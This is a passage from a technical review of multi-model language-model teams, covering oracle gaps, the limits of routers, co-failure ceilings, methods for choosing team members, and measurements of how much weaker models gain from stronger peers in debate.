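Each problem has 80 marked answers. The test pools them, deals them out at random into five new sets of 16, and computes the oracle gap again. Each problem keeps its total number of correct answers, but the answers are no longer grouped by model. Chance alone can make a model look especially skilled at a problem. In one example, the five models gave ten correct answers to a problem, and the best of them gave four, twice the average of two per model. If those ten correct answers are dealt at random into five sets, some set will contain four or more about half the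 time.

Over 2,000 reshuffles, the average gap was 0.096. Luck alone would produce about 85% of the observed gap, and 7.4% of the reshuffles gave a gap at least as large. Two other checks also suggest that luck explains most of the gap. When Cakiroglu and colleagues used eight of each model's answers to choose the best model for each problem, then scored that model on its other eight, the gap fell to 0.020. With 64 new answers per model, the gap was 0.058, and reshuffling reproduced 0.047 of it.

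Subtracting 0.096 from 0.113 leaves 0.017, but this is an unreliable estimate of the real gap. In the same paper's simulations with 16 answers per problem, the remainder came to only 14% to 35% of true gaps of 0.02 or more, and the test missed a true gap of about 0.05 half the time. The five models may therefore differ slightly, but 16 answers per problem are too few to tell.

### Teams whose members really differ

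Five seeds of one training run are among the teams least likely to have complementary strengths. Cakiroglu and colleagues also trained two models for longer, one on the geometry problems and the other on MathVista, a broader set of visual mathematics problems. Each model did better than the other on the material it was trained on. The geometry model's average success rate on geometry was 45.2%, against 38.8% for the MathVista model, which led on MathVista by 67.8% to 64.4%. On the combined 424 problems the oracle gap was 0.054, larger than in any of the 2,000 reshuffles.

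Plain reshuffling breaks down when the members differ in overall strength, as they do in most mixed teams. It hands some of the strong models' successes to the weak ones, which makes the reshuffled gap too large. A second version of the test therefore also preserves each model's total number of successes. The difference between the two versions matters a good deal for a team that joined the five original models, which have 7 billion parameters, to five with 3 billion:

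| Team (threshold 0.10) | Observed gap | Reshuffled | Reshuffled, each model's total preserved | Best router's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five seeds of one model | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.095 | +0.017 |
| Two specialists | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.028 | −0.002 |
| Five larger and five smaller models | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.103 | 0.000 |

The unequal team's gap looks like luck alone under the plain test. Under the second test, it is far larger than luck and overall strength would explain, at least if a stronger model has the same log-odds advantage on every problem. None of the router gains in the table is distinguishable from zero, so real specialization did not guarantee that a router could use it. The specialists' router began to help only at a threshold of 0.70, where sending each problem to the model trained on its source gained 0.019. The two models' strengths become distinct at that threshold because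 both can solve most problems once or twice in 16 attempts, but only one can do so reliably.

In a control experiment, Cakiroglu and colleagues created artificial specialists. They used a feature of each problem to choose one model, then moved up to two correct answers for that problem to the chosen model. A router could learn this feature, and it recovered 0.079 of a gap of 0.146. Specialization therefore helps when the question contains information that identifies the specialist.

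Teams of unrelated models give better evidence about mixed teams than seeds of one model do. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models each question ten times and gave a model credit only if most of its answers were right. Oracle accuracy fell only from 82.7% with single answers to 81.7%, and about 93% of its lead over the best router remained. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models from six families with random sampling turned off and found gaps ranging from 9.7 points on a school science test to 30.7 points on MMLU. All the gaps stayed above zero after allowing for the choice of the best model on the same questions. The gap was 20 points on GSM8K, where models can't guess from a list of options.

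*VidRouteBench* (2026) gives a more mixed result. Choosing the best video-generation system for each prompt on one run and scoring it on another kept 47% of the gap. The same analysis found almost no predictable specialization among twelve closed language models on RewardBench, a test of how well models judge responses. According to *VidRouteBench*, the results differ because its video systems included cheap and expensive settings, and the prompt is often enough to predict whether the cheap one will do.

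Sampling luck thus probably explains little of the gap in teams of different language models. The bigger problem is knowing which model to trust before the answers are graded.

### What a router must get right

A router can gain or lose only on contested questions, those on which at least one member succeeds and at least one fails. Let $D$ be the share of contested questions and $e$ the share of them on which the router picks a member that fails. Let $L$ be the oracle gap. The oracle never picks badly on a contested question, so

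$$\text{router}=\text{oracle}-D\,e,\qquad \text{best member}=\text{oracle}-L.$$

The router beats the best member exactly when $De<L$, that is, when

$$e<\frac{L}{D}.$$

For the five geometry models, $L$ was 0.113 (27 of the 240 problems) and $D$ was 0.233 (56 problems), a ratio of about 0.48. A router therefore has to pick a successful model on more than 52% of the contested problems to improve on always using the best model. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained three routers on the text of the problems. The routers picked a model that failed on 29, 28 and 23 of the 56 contested problems, compared with 27 failures for the best model. The first two therefore solved two fewer and one fewer problems than the best model, and the third solved four more. All three differences are within the margin of error. The 0.48 limit on bad choices is also uncertain, because luck affects both $L$ and $D$.

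The ratio $L/D$ is the best member's failure rate on contested questions. In the complementary pair from the previous section, the models disagree on 40 questions of 100, and the stronger one is right on 30 of them. A router that picked the right model on 70% of the contested questions would therefore do worse than sending everything to the stronger model. In the nested pair, $L$ is zero, so no router can beat the stronger model. The same condition applies to a vote, or to a discussion that always ends on one of the opening answers.

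Most routers fall far short of the oracle. When Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, even the best configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short, and the five leading methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. A simple rule that looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them did about as well as any more elaborate method. In tests on eight of the methods, combining about ten times as much training data with larger text encoders and further training added only 1.24 points.

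Lu and colleagues suggest that the routers mostly learn which models are strong overall. Choosing those models works on questions that most models can answer. On their nine-model benchmark, questions that at most three models got right made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the routers' shortfall. The routers kept choosing the generally strong models on these questions, although the correct answers were spread much more evenly across the models.

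Chen found the same thing in an extreme form with 15 models. GPT-5-mini, given each question and a summary of every model's strengths, sent every question to the single best model and so gained nothing. Three trained routers recovered at most 9% of the gap, which is statistically compatible with zero. The best routers that Shihab and colleagues tested recovered 7.5% to 14.4%. As they point out, a router's failure shows only that this router could not find the information, which may still be in the question.

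The most interesting suggestion for mixed teams in *The Routing Plateau* is to let a router see part of each model's attempt. Deliberating models already see their peers' full solutions, so they may recognize a correct answer even when the question alone does not indicate which model would find it. The poor results of routing do not settle whether models do recognize it, so experiments are needed.

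### The co-failure ceiling

Oracle accuracy is the ceiling for any rule that selects among existing answers. Chen writes it as $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of questions on which every member fails, so the most that a router, vote or cascade can gain over the best member is

$$(1-\beta)-\text{accuracy of the best member}.$$

The formula is useful because one marked test is enough to estimate $\beta$ before anyone builds a router. On MATH-500, for example, the lower end of the 95% interval for $\beta$ is 3.0%, which puts the ceiling at 97.0% or less. Since the best model scored 83.6%, no selection rule is likely to gain more than about 13.4 points. If running all the models would cost more than that gain is worth, there is no reason to build the router.

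Chen found considerably different ceilings for different tasks, though the number of models differed too:

| Task | Questions on which all models failed | 95% interval | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (67 models) | 17 of 330 | 3.0–8.1% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 5 of 63 | 2.6–17.6% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice (52 models) | 0 of 130 | 0–3% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond, free answers | 10 of 79 | 6.2–22.0% | 87.3% |

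The best model solved 82.5% of the programming problems, and perfect selection could add another 9.6 points. The models shared only five failures, too few to show whether they fail together more often in programming than in mathematics. The difference between the multiple-choice and free-answer forms of GPQA is much clearer. Lucky guesses raise the multiple-choice ceiling, so the free-answer figure is probably the better guide for open-ended work.

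These ceilings also overstate what any real team could achieve. Removing models from a pool can only increase the share of questions on which all the remaining ones fail, so three models from the list of 67 would have a lower ceiling than the full list. Pairwise correlations cannot determine the ceiling, and they also estimated it poorly. A standard statistical model fitted to them on MATH-500 predicted a $\beta$ of 2.1%, less than half the observed 5.2%, and the error grew with the size of the pool.

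According to Chen, the ceiling also limits debate if the final answer is one of the members' answers. A discussion can exceed the ceiling when it produces a new correct answer, as in Du and colleagues' file-download problem. An experimenter could measure how often this happens by counting correct final answers on questions that every agent got wrong at round 0. Some of these answers would again be correct by luck, so a fair test has to give the same models the same number of fresh attempts without discussion.

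### Complementarity depends on the token limit

A model may fail a question because it lacks the knowledge or because it reaches the length limit before finishing its answer. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) gave four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters the same three tests under seven answer-length limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They counted unfinished answers as wrong.

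On GSM8K, the oracle gap was 16.9 points at a limit of 256 tokens and only 3.5 points at 4,096. At the higher limit, most of the models could solve most of these simple problems, so choosing among their answers added little. On the harder tests, the gap grew with the limit, to 12.8 points on MATH-500 and 27.8 points on GPQA Diamond. When answers must be very short, almost every model fails on hard questions, so an oracle has few correct answers to choose from.

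The ranking of the models also changed. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3 70B led at 256 tokens, with 62.4% against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B, but GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens with almost 95%. On GPQA, the smallest model, Llama-3 8B, came first at 512 tokens with 21.2%. One model may therefore be stronger than another only under the conditions in which they were tested. This matters in deliberation, where experimenters often limit the length of each message to save money.

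Some of the measured complementarity comes from unfinished answers. Even at the highest token limit, Qwen-3 32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA questions. On the 71 questions that all four models finished, GPT-OSS scored 85.9%, so the oracle gap there can't have exceeded 14.1 points, about half the 27.8-point gap on the whole test. Those questions were probably easier than the rest, which would also shrink the gap, but with a higher limit the models might well be less complementary than the whole-test gap implies.

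Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that models sometimes lost a correct answer when the limit rose, on 3% to 19% of questions even after excluding unfinished answers. They call this overthinking, but a limit only cuts an answer off, and the experiment set the models' sampling randomness to zero, so an answer that was complete at 512 tokens should have been the same at 1,024. If it changed, a simpler explanation is that the runs were probably not fully repeatable, and chance would then account for part of these oracle gaps too.

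### Choosing a team by its measured strengths

Someone who wants the highest oracle accuracy can start with one model and repeatedly add whichever model solves the most questions that all current members get wrong. Shihab and colleagues prove that this greedy method recovers at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the failures that the best possible choice of the same size would recover. But a lone correct member rarely wins a vote, so a useful selection rule has to account for how good the members are as well as how they differ.

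Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, combine three measurements. The first is the members' average accuracy. The second is how independently they fail, for which they use Yule's $Q$. In the letters of the two-by-two table in the previous section,

$$Q=\frac{ad-bc}{ad+bc}.$$

It is 1 when one model's successes all lie within the other's and 0 when the two models' successes are independent. The complementary pair has a $Q$ of 0.25 and the nested pair a $Q$ of 1. The third measurement is the average divergence between the probabilities that two models give to the answer options, which picks up differences even when both models choose the same letter. The score of a team is

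$$z(\text{accuracy})+0.13\,z(1-\bar Q)+0.05\,z(\text{divergence}),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average over all pairs in the team and $z$ puts each quantity on a common scale relative to the available models. With weights this small, accuracy decides most choices, and the other two terms matter mainly when candidates are close.

Teng and colleagues used the score to choose teams of three from 11 open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The teams did not deliberate. Each model gave probabilities for the answer options without writing out any reasoning, and a program combined them using either a fixed rule, such as averaging, or a rule learned from examples with known answers. With the best learned rule, the teams averaged 75.52% accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 74.72% for teams chosen by accuracy alone, a gain of 0.80 points (95% interval 0.44 to 1.16). The gain was between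 0.24 and 0.66 points with the other three rules, and 0.31 points on six further tests.

On four of the seven tests, both methods chose the same team, so there was no gain. On the other three, CommonsenseQA, MMLU-Pro and OpenBookQA (a school science test), replacing a member with a more complementary one added an average of 1.87 points under the best learned rule. This fits Donghwan Kim's audit, in which differences in the models' errors were modestly informative after accounting for accuracy. Computing the complementarity score takes only a few hundred marked questions. But because the gains were small and limited to three tests, the method is a refinement of choosing by accuracy rather than a replacement for it.

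Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *You're Hired*, tested more ways of choosing a team and more ways of using it. They selected four models from a pool of ten, all variants of one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and four from a more varied pool of 32. Some selectors simply took the largest models or those with the best individual scores. Others looked for the greatest difference between members, as measured by:

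- the models' written descriptions, including their stated specialties;
- performance profiles over ten benchmarks;
- abilities estimated with item response theory, starting from the two strongest models so that weak but unusual ones would not fill the team.

A further selector first kept the stronger half of the pool, according to item response theory, and then looked for different descriptions.

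The teams worked in four ways. In one, a language model routed each question to the member whose description fitted it best. In another, members repeatedly criticized and revised a shared draft, which is the closest of the four to deliberation. The remaining two merged the models' parameters into one model or fused their written answers. The tests were GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a set of Python programming problems called MBPP. These are the results, in percent, for teams that revised a shared draft, with the three tests averaged in the last two columns:

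| Selector | GSM8K (pool of 32) | TruthfulQA (pool of 32) | MBPP (pool of 32) | Average (pool of 32) | Average (pool of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.8 | 45.4 | 50.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Largest models | 74.6 | 57.9 | 48.5 | 60.3 | – |
| Best individual scores | 83.6 | 24.8 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 48.8 |
| Different descriptions | 87.9 | 59.5 | 53.4 | 66.9 | 43.2 |
| Different profiles | 80.6 | 40.5 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 28.2 |
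| Item response theory | 84.3 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 65.5 | 50.9 |
| Stronger half, then descriptions | 82.5 | 65.0 | 58.7 | 68.7 | 47.4 |
| *One model, the best single model* | 82.9 | 46.0 | 55.9 | 61.6 | 57.3 |

In the large pool, selection by item response theory beat selection by individual scores by almost 11 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from TruthfulQA, where the team chosen by individual scores got only 24.8%. On GSM8K it gained 0.7 points, and on MBPP it lost one point. In the small pool of ten similar models, the average gain was two points. Choosing models with different descriptions worked very well in the large pool but worse than random selection in the small one. Choosing models with different profiles worked worst of all in the small pool, scoring only 12.2% on GSM8K, perhaps because that rule didn't exclude weak models.

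The selectors did less well against the best single model. In the pool of ten, every selector in the table scored below it on average. In the pool of 32, several beat it, but again mainly on TruthfulQA, where the model that Cao and colleagues treat as the best single model scored 46.0%. Randomly chosen teams with a router averaged 58.0% there, so a better single model for TruthfulQA may well have been available.

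A team that works well with one method can do badly with another. The four models whose descriptions differed most scored 87.9% on GSM8K when they revised a shared draft, but 21.7% when a router chose among them. The router relied on the descriptions and evidently sent many arithmetic problems to models that could not solve them. In the shared draft, a capable member could correct what the others had written. A selector tested on voting or routing may therefore be a poor guide to which models will deliberate well.

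The headline figure in *You're Hired*, an improvement of up to 36.1% over simpler ways of choosing, should be read with the same caution as an oracle gap. Cao and colleagues compared 15 selectors beyond the simple baselines in 24 combinations of pool, test and method, and the largest of that many differences will be partly luck. The differences between the teams are often far larger than the tests' sampling error, so the teams really did differ. But most selectors contributed only one team in each combination, which is not enough to show that the same selector would choose well from another pool. Cao and colleagues conclude that no selector is best everywhere, and recommend those based on observed capabilities as the safest default.

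*Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds Through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (Fang, Wei and Chen, 2026) describes a system that chooses which model works next as the answer develops, rather than fixing the team's roles in advance. Three models each write a draft, a coordinating model lists the faults in each, and the program keeps the draft with the fewest. It then passes this draft to the model with the best predicted chance of fixing the remaining faults, and stops when a revision makes the draft worse or no faults are left. Averaged over four tests, this beat the strongest alternative by 3.45 points with models of about 14 billion parameters and by 2.83 points with models of about 30 billion. The gain was smallest where one model was already far ahead. On MATH-500, the team of smaller models scored 89.98%, while its best member scored 88.96% alone and 89.88% when it combined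 three of its own answers.

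## How much a weaker model gains from a stronger peer

Most studies of mixed teams report only the team's final vote. That vote can improve because the stronger members outvote the weaker ones, even if no weaker model corrects a mistake. In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam and colleagues scored the receivers separately from the peer, so their experiments show most clearly what one model gains from another.

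### Separating the peer's help from self-revision

A "direction" in this study is a combination of receiver, peer and test. For each direction, Nilayam and colleagues gave the same questions to three teams:

- three copies of the receiver, written $[R,R,R]$;
- three copies of the peer, $[P,P,P]$;
- two receivers and one peer, $[R,R,P]$.

In a fourth team, the peer was instructed to defend a wrong answer, and the receivers' gains disappeared. Every team answered at round 0 and then revised four times. The main results cover only the first exchange, before the agents' revisions have influenced one another.

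Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be the receivers' accuracy before and after that exchange (or the peer's accuracy, in the team of peers). The capability gap and the gain are

$$\Gamma=A_0^{[P,P,P]}-A_0^{[R,R,R]},$$

$$\text{gain}=\big(A_1^{[R,R,P]}-A_0^{[R,R,P]}\big)-\big(A_1^{[R,R,R]}-A_0^{[R,R,R]}\big).$$

The second bracket is the change that occurs when receivers read only copies of themselves. For the remaining measures, let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be 1 if a receiver's answer is right before and after the exchange, and let $C_0^P$ be 1 if the peer's opening answer is right. Then

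$$\text{recovery}=\Pr(C_1=1\mid C_0=0),\qquad \text{corruption}=\Pr(C_1=0\mid C_0=1),$$

$$\text{reception: }\rho=\Pr(C_1=1\mid C_0=0,\;C_0^P=1).$$

Qwen-7B gained 7.89 points of accuracy from working with Gemma-3-12B on the 262 hardest problems in MATH-500. At round 0, Qwen scored 58.7% and Gemma 67.8%, a gap of 9.1 points. In a team of its own copies, Qwen corrected 2.9% of its wrong answers and changed 2.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy barely moved. With Gemma, those rates were 25.3% and 4.7%. When Qwen was wrong and Gemma was right, Qwen switched to the right answer 62.2% of the time.

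The subtraction matters more for other models. GPT-4.1 corrected 26.6% of its wrong answers when it read only copies of itself, and 41.8% alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the control, the full 41.8% would be attributed to Gemini. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found even more spontaneous revision. On MMLU-Pro questions where five GPT-4o agents disagreed, an agent changed its answer in 37% of cases without any information from its peers.

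A team of copies and a model revising alone are slightly different controls. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that, on a hard subset of MMLU, all three models it tested did at least as well revising alone as in a team of copies. If working with copies of itself makes a model worse, subtracting that change from its gain with a peer makes the peer look more helpful than it was. This happened with Llama-1B, the smallest receiver in Nilayam and colleagues' study. Its accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.5% alongside Gemma-2B, but its gain counts as 5.0 points because the team of copies lost about three.

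### Gains where the peer is better at the task

The nine main directions use the hard MATH problems and GSM8K:

| Receiver | Peer | Test | Gap (points) | Reception | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | MATH | −9.7 | 14.7% | +1.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | GSM8K | −4.8 | 36.9% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | MATH | −3.5 | 32.5% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MATH | +3.5 | 83.3% | +4.8 |
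| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +4.3 | 83.1% | +4.8 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | GSM8K | +4.8 | 78.5% | +3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +14.7 | 63.0% | +11.1 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | GSM8K (100 questions) | +23.3 | 17.9% | +5.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | MATH | +36.0 | 71.0% | +28.2 |

Receivers gained 9.58 points on average when the peer was better at the task, compared with 0.49 points when it was worse. All six gains from a better peer were positive, but Llama-70B raises their average considerably, and the median is only about 4.9 points. The six results are also not fully independent, because GPT-OSS-120B is the peer in three of them.

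Almost all of the improvement came from corrected mistakes. Averaged over the nine directions, recovery was 20.4 points higher than in the teams of copies, while corruption hardly changed. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, an earlier study by the same group (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026), reports a large gain for a weak receiver from one capable peer. With GPT-OSS-120B on the team, the share of its own answers that Llama-70B corrected in the first exchange rose from 1.3% to 27.3%. Its accuracy after the last round was 71%, compared with 42% in a team of copies. The study used the same models and test as the last row of the table, so its result is not a separate confirmation.

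*When Order Matters* (2026) offers some independent support from a different format, in which two weaker agents speak in turn before the strong one. Each extra point of capability gap was associated with a 0.37-point increase in final accuracy. But a team with a more accurate member has more right answers before discussion starts, so this figure does not isolate what the weaker agents gained. A stronger peer also doesn't guarantee improvement. On CommonsenseQA, Wynn and colleagues found that debate made every team they tested worse, and they observed declines even where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

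Nilayam and colleagues also tested a weaker peer outside mathematics, on 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining several facts and writing an answer rather than choosing from options. Qwen-7B scored 10.8 points below its two Gemma-3-12B receivers. Its messages still influenced Gemma. Reception was 62.5%, whereas Gemma corrected only 4.9% of its mistakes when Qwen was wrong too. Qwen's presence raised Gemma's recovery by 9.7 points and its corruption by 9.3 points, and because Gemma was right on a little under half of the questions, the two effects nearly cancelled. The gain was 1.17 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 5.0. A receiver can therefore change many answers after reading a weaker peer and still end up about as accurate as before.

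### The same receiver with different peers

The nine directions differ in receiver, peer and often test, so the size of the gap is not the only thing that could explain the gains. Nilayam and colleagues therefore kept Qwen-7B as the receiver and the hard MATH problems as the test, and changed only the peer:

| Peer | Gap (points) | Reception | Gain after one exchange | Gain after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
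| Qwen-72B | 7.1 | 52.2% | 3.4 | – |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.1 | 62.2% | 7.89 | 11.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5 | 60.4% | 16.92 | 21.37 |

Replacing Gemma with GPT-OSS more than doubled both the gap and the gain, while reception stayed near 61%. The gain rose by 9.0 points, with an interval from 5.1 to 12.9. The change in reception is much less certain. Its interval runs from −13 to +10 points, so a moderate rise or fall could easily have gone unnoticed.

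This is the strongest evidence that a more capable peer brings a larger gain, though the peers also differ in how they write and argue. Nilayam and colleagues added Qwen-72B partly to test whether a model learns more easily from a related model, and they found no sign that it does.

### Gap times reception

In the nested pair of the 100-question example, the weaker model is right only where the stronger one is also right. The capability gap then equals the share of questions that only the stronger model gets right, and multiplying it by reception gives the share that the weaker model will correct. This suggests a general rule:

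$$\text{gain}\approx\kappa\,\max(0,\Gamma)\,\rho,$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant to be fitted. Across the nine directions, $\kappa$ came out at 1.09 and the rule accounted for 99.5% of the variation in the gains, compared with 77.6% for the gap alone.

Such a close fit is less impressive than it looks, because reception and the gain both come from the same revised answers. For a nearly nested pair, the rule does little more than count the corrections that make up the gain. Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the fit is partly built in and is not independent evidence.

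The rule's advantage over the gap alone also depends on a single direction. Without Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, the gap alone explains 99.25% of the variation and the rule explains 99.51%. In the other five directions with a stronger peer, reception was between 63% and 83%, so multiplying by it changes little. Only Llama-1B had both a large gap and low reception, and its reception figure is based on 56 cases from 100 questions.

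A better test is to predict gains that were not used in the fit. With the constants from the nine directions and reception measured with Gemma, the rule predicts that Qwen-7B will gain 15.1 points from GPT-OSS. It actually gained 16.9. With reception measured with GPT-OSS instead, the rule predicts a gain of 6.6 points from Gemma, and the actual gain was 7.9. Both predictions are good, but reception may not be the reason. A straight line fitted to the other eight directions, without Llama-1B or reception, predicts about 17.0 and 7.7, which is closer in both cases. The rule is closer for Qwen-72B, which gained 3.4 points. The rule predicts 4.6 and the line predicts 6.1.

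Reception must matter in principle, since a model that ignored every message would gain nothing from its peer. But the experimental evidence so far that gains rise with the gap between the two models is much clearer than the evidence that they rise with reception.

### What an average gap misses

In both versions of the 100-question example, model A is right on 80 questions and model B on 60. Suppose B is the receiver and its reception is 60%. The gap is 20 points, so with $\kappa$ set to 1 the rule predicts a gain of 12 points for both pairs.

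For the nested pair, this is correct. A alone is right on 20 questions, and B corrects 12 of them. In the complementary pair, A alone is right on 30 questions, so B corrects 18. But B is also right on ten questions that A gets wrong, and it may abandon some of those answers. Whether B gains more than 12 points depends on how many it keeps.

Let $S$ be the share of questions on which only the peer is right, $T$ the share on which only the receiver is right, and $\eta$ the chance that the receiver abandons its right answer in the second case. Since the gap is $S-T$, the net change on these questions is

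$$S\rho-T\eta=(S-T)\rho+T(\rho-\eta).$$

The first term on the right is the rule. The second depends on how much more often the receiver follows the peer when the peer is right than when it is wrong. If B follows A equally often in both cases, it loses six of its ten answers and gains 12 points overall. If it loses only two, it gains 16. In the nested pair $T$ is zero, so better judgment about when to follow the peer can't add anything.

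Nilayam and colleagues measured all four quantities:

| Receiver and peer | Only peer right | Of these, corrected | Only receiver right | Of these, spoiled | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2% | 83.3% | 6.5% | 24.3% | +6.0 |
| Llama-8B, Qwen-7B | 8.0% | 78.5% | 3.1% | 84.2% | +3.7 |
| Qwen-7B, Gemma-3-12B | 16.5% | 62.2% | 7.5% | 31.4% | +7.9 |
| Qwen-7B, GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2% | 60.4% | 2.0% | 31.2% | +14.6 |
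| Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-7B (MuSiQue) | 10.7% | 62.5% | 21.8% | 23.7% | +1.5 |

Llama-8B abandoned its answer about as often when Qwen was wrong as when Qwen was right, and its gain is close to what the rule predicts. GPT-4.1 was far more selective, which explains how it could gain 4.8 points from Gemini when the gap between them was only 3.5 points. Gemma would have lost about seven points on MuSiQue if it had followed Qwen's wrong answers as often as the right ones.

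The table also helps explain Qwen-7B's larger gain from GPT-OSS. The gap more than doubled, but the share of questions that only the peer answered correctly rose by just half. The rest of the increase came from the fall in $T$, which left Qwen with fewer correct answers to lose.

Nilayam and colleagues checked whether $S\rho$, the corrections alone, described the nine gains better than the rule did. It did slightly worse, accounting for 96.8% of the variation. Most of the large gains came from nearly nested pairs, where $S$ and the gap are almost the same. The difference between $S$ and the gap should matter most for two models of similar accuracy that fail on different questions, which is the kind of team people hope to build.

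Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, arrive at a similar division from theory. They model an agent's belief in the correct answer, $p$, as a quantity that changes both with its peers' answers and with its own criticism of what it reads. If the agent has $n$ peers whose average belief is $\bar p$, their setup implies

$$\text{expected new belief}=p+\frac{\delta+wn(\bar p-p)}{M}.$$

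Here $w$ is the weight the agent gives each peer, $M$ is the total of all the weights and is positive, and $\delta$ measures how far the agent's own criticism favors the correct answer. Liu and colleagues study teams of copies of one model. They assume the copies' beliefs are equal on average, so the term with $\bar p-p$ drops out and only good criticism can help. In a mixed team, a weaker agent can improve without any critical ability because its peer is right more often. The stronger agent needs criticism to offset the pull of its weaker peers.

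### Transfer or joint competence

There are two explanations for why mixed teams sometimes do well. One is transfer, where one member can already solve the problem and the others adopt its solution. The other is joint competence, where the exchange produces a solution that no member could have found alone.

Transfer explains most of what Nilayam and colleagues observed. Receivers gained when the peer was more accurate and hardly gained otherwise. With more rounds, they moved closer to the peer's level. After four exchanges with GPT-OSS, which started at 80.2%, Qwen-7B scored 79.2%. At their best, Qwen-72B closed 99% of the gap to its peer, Llama-8B 91%, Llama-70B 77% and Llama-1B only 25%. The two GPT-4.1 directions are exceptions because GPT-4.1's gain eventually exceeded the whole gap.

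Nilayam and colleagues also report that in five teams with detailed records, the majority answer was never more accurate than the peer. These are the best rounds for each, in percent:

| Team | Peer with its own copies | Peer in the mixed team | Team majority | Any member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama-70B, one GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1 | 80.4 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Two GPT-4.1, one GPT-OSS-120B | 80.8 | 81.4 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
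| Two GPT-4.1, one Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash, one GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 87.4 |
| Two Llama-1B, one Gemma-2B | 61.0 | 61.0 | 48.0 | 71.0 |

The comparison uses the peer's score inside the mixed team, where the peer can also improve by reading the others. In the fourth row, GPT-4.1 scored almost seven points more alongside two Geminis than with its own copies. A fairer test of joint competence compares the majority with the stronger model among its own copies. By that standard, the three teams of GPT-4.1 with a comparable model finished 0.6 to 1.1 points ahead. These differences are small and come from the best of several rounds, chosen afterwards, so they leave the question open.

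In the nine directions with a stronger peer, including those with Qwen-7B as the fixed receiver, the full deliberation used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as a single answer from the peer. Even the team's best round beat that answer in only three of the nine.

Counting individual questions gives a more direct test. Depending on the team, the final majority was right on 1.0% to 2.6% of all questions even though every member had been wrong at round 0. It was wrong on 6.9% to 30.0% even though at least one member had been right at round 0. So the exchange produced some new correct answers, but it lost several times as many that at least one member already had. Some of the new correct answers may be due to luck, because Nilayam and colleagues did not rule this out by comparing them with an equal number of fresh attempts.

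In another experiment, they gave three Gemma agents different instructions and different amounts of sampling randomness, to create useful disagreement without using different models. At least one of these agents was right on 70.0% of the problems at round 0, compared with 67.8% for identical agents, but the accuracy of the majority answer peaked at only 63.7%, compared with 67.9% for identical agents. The varied agents were also more than seven points less accurate from the start, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of diversity itself. Across a wider range of tasks in *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best single-model teams, which is what we would expect from transfer.

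A weaker model can gain from a stronger one without copying its answer. Nilayam and colleagues' agents saw each other's answers and reasoning together, so reception can't distinguish a receiver that follows an argument from one that adopts the final number. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) comes closer to separating the two. A larger "teacher" model sent a smaller "student" background facts or a first step, without stating the answer. On StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, Flan-T5-Large's accuracy rose from 58% to 63% when it used explanations from the larger Flan-T5-XL. LLaMA-7B gained about eight points from LLaMA-65B's explanations. The students evidently used the content of the explanations, although a well-chosen fact can make a yes-or-no answer almost obvious.

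Saha and colleagues also found that a smaller teacher model made a larger student model perform worse when it explained randomly chosen questions, but could help when it explained only the questions where it predicted an explanation would be useful. In the main version of this method, the teacher had access to the correct answers. The result therefore shows that weaker models' explanations can help stronger models, but not that weaker models can predict, without the answers, when their explanations will help.

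### Help with particular subjects

A capability gap between two models is specific to one test and can reverse on another, so it is not a general ranking. In the ORCA results described earlier, Grok leads Gemini by ten points in biology and chemistry, but Gemini leads in statistics. If the findings about the gap also apply to individual subjects, Gemini should gain from Grok in biology and chemistry, and Grok should gain from Gemini in statistics.

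Researchers seem not to have taken two models that lead in different subjects and measured each model's gain in both. In Nilayam and colleagues' study, no two models swap rank between tests. Gemma-3-12B led Qwen-7B by about ten points on both the MATH problems and MuSiQue. The study tested the effect of a stronger peer only on mathematics, so the finding that models gain from a more capable peer has not been extended to other subjects under these controls.

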